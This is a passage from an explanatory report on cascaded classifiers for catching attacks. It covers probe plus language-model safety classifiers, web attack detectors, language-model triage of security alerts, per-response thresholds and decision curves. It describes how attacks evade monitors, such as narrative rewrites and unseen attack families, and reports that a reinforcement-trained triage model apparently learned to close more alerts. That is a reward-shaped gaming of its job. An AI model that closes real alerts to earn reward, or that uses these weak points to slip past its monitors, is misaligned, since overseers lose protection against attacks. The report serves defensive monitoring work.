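Cunningham and colleagues also measured whether their classifiers made different errors. On about 7,000 attempted attacks, the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less closely than those of two text-reading classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text-reading classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. A likely reason is that the probe uses the main model's internal activations, while the other classifiers read the text.

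In the Gemini cascade, by contrast, the probe classifies the clear cases at both ends of its scale, and a language model classifies those in between. Kramár and colleagues evaluated it with the same weighted error measure they used to set thresholds. The error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. A cascade that sent about 8% of cases to Flash had a lower error than either, though that error appears only in a plot and the error bars are wide.

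They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. That figure may come from a different setting, because sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. (An appendix gives the share as about 3%.) The error rose again when more cases went to Flash than in the best setting, so the probe must have been right about some clear cases that Flash got wrong.

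The weakness of this design is that Flash never receives attacks that the probe scores very low. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as narratives, half as many as the probe, but the cascade can recover only those of the probe's misses that score near the probe's threshold.

### Attacks that never reach the second stage

A first-stage classifier can do very well in testing and still fail to escalate new kinds of attack. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested first-stage classifiers for web requests, each of which could escalate 5% of harmless traffic. They left one family of attacks out of training at a time. One family was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside a website's public folders.

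ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned as a detector, escalated 99.8% of path traversal attacks when its training data included that family of attacks. When the data didn't, it escalated between 50% and 81%, depending on the training run. Each of those runs still escalated at least 98.4% of attacks from the families it was trained on, so a test on only those families would not have revealed the drop.

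Kisielewicz and colleagues tested three pairs of first-stage models on seven attack families, escalating a request if either model flagged it. No pair caught significantly more attacks than its better member did alone. Together, the two models can escalate at most 5% of harmless traffic, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

A lightweight filter in front of a good classifier can also discard many attacks. Jev, a commercial classifier, escalated 98% of recent exploits when it processed all the traffic. The share fell to 73% when a standard set of firewall rules selected a fifth of the traffic for it to process. *WebOverlay* (2026) reports a similar failure in a harmless task, finding pop-ups that cover web pages. A lightweight first stage that halved the second stage's traffic discarded about a third of the real pop-ups because it ranked pages poorly.

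Another approach is to make it harder to dismiss a case. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a monitor for attacks and faults in water networks, in which a fast model can close a case only by classifying it as benign. In one version, a second classifier must also classify the case as benign, and a slower language model reviews all other cases. Two classifiers that each wrongly dismissed 5% of attacks would both dismiss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but 5% if they made the same errors.

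### Language models that triage security alerts

A second stage can also discard attacks that the first found. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the computer systems of a large technology company, including attacks and harmless activity that resembles them. In one comparison, the first stage raised alerts for 39 of 73 attacks. A language model then read each alert and could close it as benign.

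| Second stage | Attacks still detected | False alarms per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but that alone doesn't show whether the review was worthwhile. Over the day and a half of the test, Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms and 12 attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than four times as bad as a false alarm. The simulation had an unrealistic number of attacks, about 49 a day. With one a day and the same error rates, the review would be worthwhile if a missed attack were less than about 180 times as bad as a false alarm, but a catastrophe is far worse than that.

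Canale's recommended design limits in advance which alerts the model can close. Rare and severe signals go straight to human analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model reads the rest and can close an alert only if its stated confidence that the alert is benign is at least 90%.

In three simulations, the first stage of this design detected 61% of attacks with 17.8 false alarms a day. Adding Gemini 4 cut the false alarms to 5.8 a day without losing an attack. Few detections depended on the model, since 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of its output. In three new simulations, the model lost four of the 23 attacks that did depend on its output, and the system detected 57% of attacks overall. The system detected only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning the rules, because the first stage rarely flagged them.

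Most of the improvement from 37% to 61% came from better detection before the model. In one simulation, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when it followed the original first stage and 67% when it followed the improved one, with the same number of false alarms. The limits on closing alerts prevented four attacks from being dismissed across the three simulations and added 2.5 false alarms a day, which is worthwhile at almost any plausible cost ratio.

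Canale also trained a small model for triage by reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and nothing for sending one to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned 0.5 for sending one to review. Closing an alert therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%, because these rewards make closing an attack only 1.5 times as bad as sending a false alarm to review.

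The model closed 36% of the alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training and between 43% and 86% afterwards, depending on the run. Canale considers the rewards a plausible explanation for the increase but could not test this directly. A fivefold penalty for closing an alert about an attack gave mixed results.

### A separate threshold for each response

As in suicide prediction, each response to a score needs its own threshold. The formula used there, $p>c/(eL)$, compares a response with doing nothing. An organisation with several responses available, from keeping a record to calling the police, should instead compare each one with the next milder one. If stepping up costs an extra $\Delta c$ and averts an extra share $\Delta e$ of the loss $L$, it is worthwhile when

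$$p>\frac{\Delta c}{\Delta e\,L}.$$

The figures below are invented and assume a loss of $1 million from each dangerous conversation. Each row adds to the one above it.

| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | $0.01 | 1% | 0.0001% | about 1,000,000 |
| Ask the user's purpose | $0.10 | 2% | 0.0005% | about 200,000 |
| Fall back to a weaker model | $2 | 20% | 0.001% | about 100,000 |
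| Send to a human reviewer | $10 | 20% | 0.005% | about 20,000 |
| Block the account | $1,000 | 20% | 0.5% | about 200 |
| Report to the police | $20,000 | 20% | 10% | 9 |

Under these assumptions, the average flag from setting B has a 0.05% chance of being dangerous, which justifies a human review but not a block. Flags that the second stage confirms have an average chance of 4.5%, which is enough for a temporary block while someone reads the conversation. The company should call the police only if the reviewer's findings raise the probability above 10%. Setting B can therefore be a sensible trigger for switching to a weaker model, as with Fable 5's fallback, but its flags alone are far too unreliable to justify a police report.

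A mild response isn't worthwhile if it comes too late. Logging a conversation won't prevent an attack if one answer is enough to enable it and nobody reads the log until the next day. Asking about a user's purpose helps little if attackers lie. The lowest thresholds are also too low to check against real cases, so in practice a company would have to set them by how much traffic it has the capacity to log or divert.

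Automatic response is faster than human review but can contain fewer attacks. When Canale's system acted on the language model's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of nine minutes and needed six human reviews a day. Two of its 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity. When a person reviewed every alert, the system contained 32 attacks in a median of 29 minutes but needed 76 reviews a day. Canale recommends automatic action only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

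### Alarms that state their own likelihood

Reviewers can also vary their responses if an alarm indicates how likely it is to be true. Wiczorek and Manzey studied these likelihood alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. The alarms have several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", so people can double-check selectively instead of ignoring alarms or checking every one.

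Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, cite earlier evidence that three-level alarms can reduce the problems of ordinary alarms and help people decide more accurately. In an early laboratory test, colour-coded and spoken likelihood alarms helped people divide their attention between two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

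In the running example, the company could label setting A's flags "higher risk" and the ones that only setting B adds "lower risk". About one in 110 of the first group is dangerous, compared with one in 21,000 of the second, a difference of nearly 200-fold. Without labels, reviewers couldn't tell the groups apart and would waste most of their limited time on the second.

People may stop reading the lower-risk group, just as researchers have feared that pilots might ignore low-likelihood warnings. The company would then lose 0.9 catches a day, everything it gained by adopting setting B. The right amount of checking depends partly on what a check costs. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey examined this factor, among others, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*. But no laboratory session is long enough to show how people treat an alarm that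 is right once in 21,000 times.

### Comparing settings with decision curves

When people disagree about the cost ratio, decision-curve analysis shows how much the disagreement matters. Andrew Vickers and colleagues developed it for medical tests. It calculates a classifier's net benefit, which is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive counted as $1/r$ of a true one:

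$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{1}{N}\left(TP-\frac{FP}{r}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of cases. The analyst plots this for a range of thresholds, each implying its own cost ratio, and compares the classifier with flagging everything and flagging nothing. Flagging nothing always scores zero. The table gives the running example's net benefit for a whole day, in catches.

| Cost ratio | Setting A | Setting B | Setting B, then second stage | Flag everything |
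|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | −190 | 7.4 | −9,990 |
| 10,000 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 | −90 |
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0 |

People who put the cost ratio between 100 and 10,000 can agree on the cascade without agreeing on the exact ratio. Someone who puts it at 100,000 would prefer B alone, but accepting the cascade would mean only 0.3 fewer catches a day.

Flores and colleagues point out that decision-curve analysis does not show which option is better overall when two curves cross, as those for B and the cascade do at a ratio of 40,000. The method's developers have avoided summarising a curve by the area under it. Net benefit also assumes a fixed base rate. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, the same two curves would cross at a ratio of 400,000.

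For rare catastrophes, measuring true positives is the larger problem. At a cost ratio of 10,000, catching one more attack matters as much as avoiding 10,000 false alarms, so the comparison between the cascade and setting B depends almost entirely on their estimated sensitivities. In a test on 30 known attacks, the cascade would be expected to miss about two and setting B fewer than one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart reliably.
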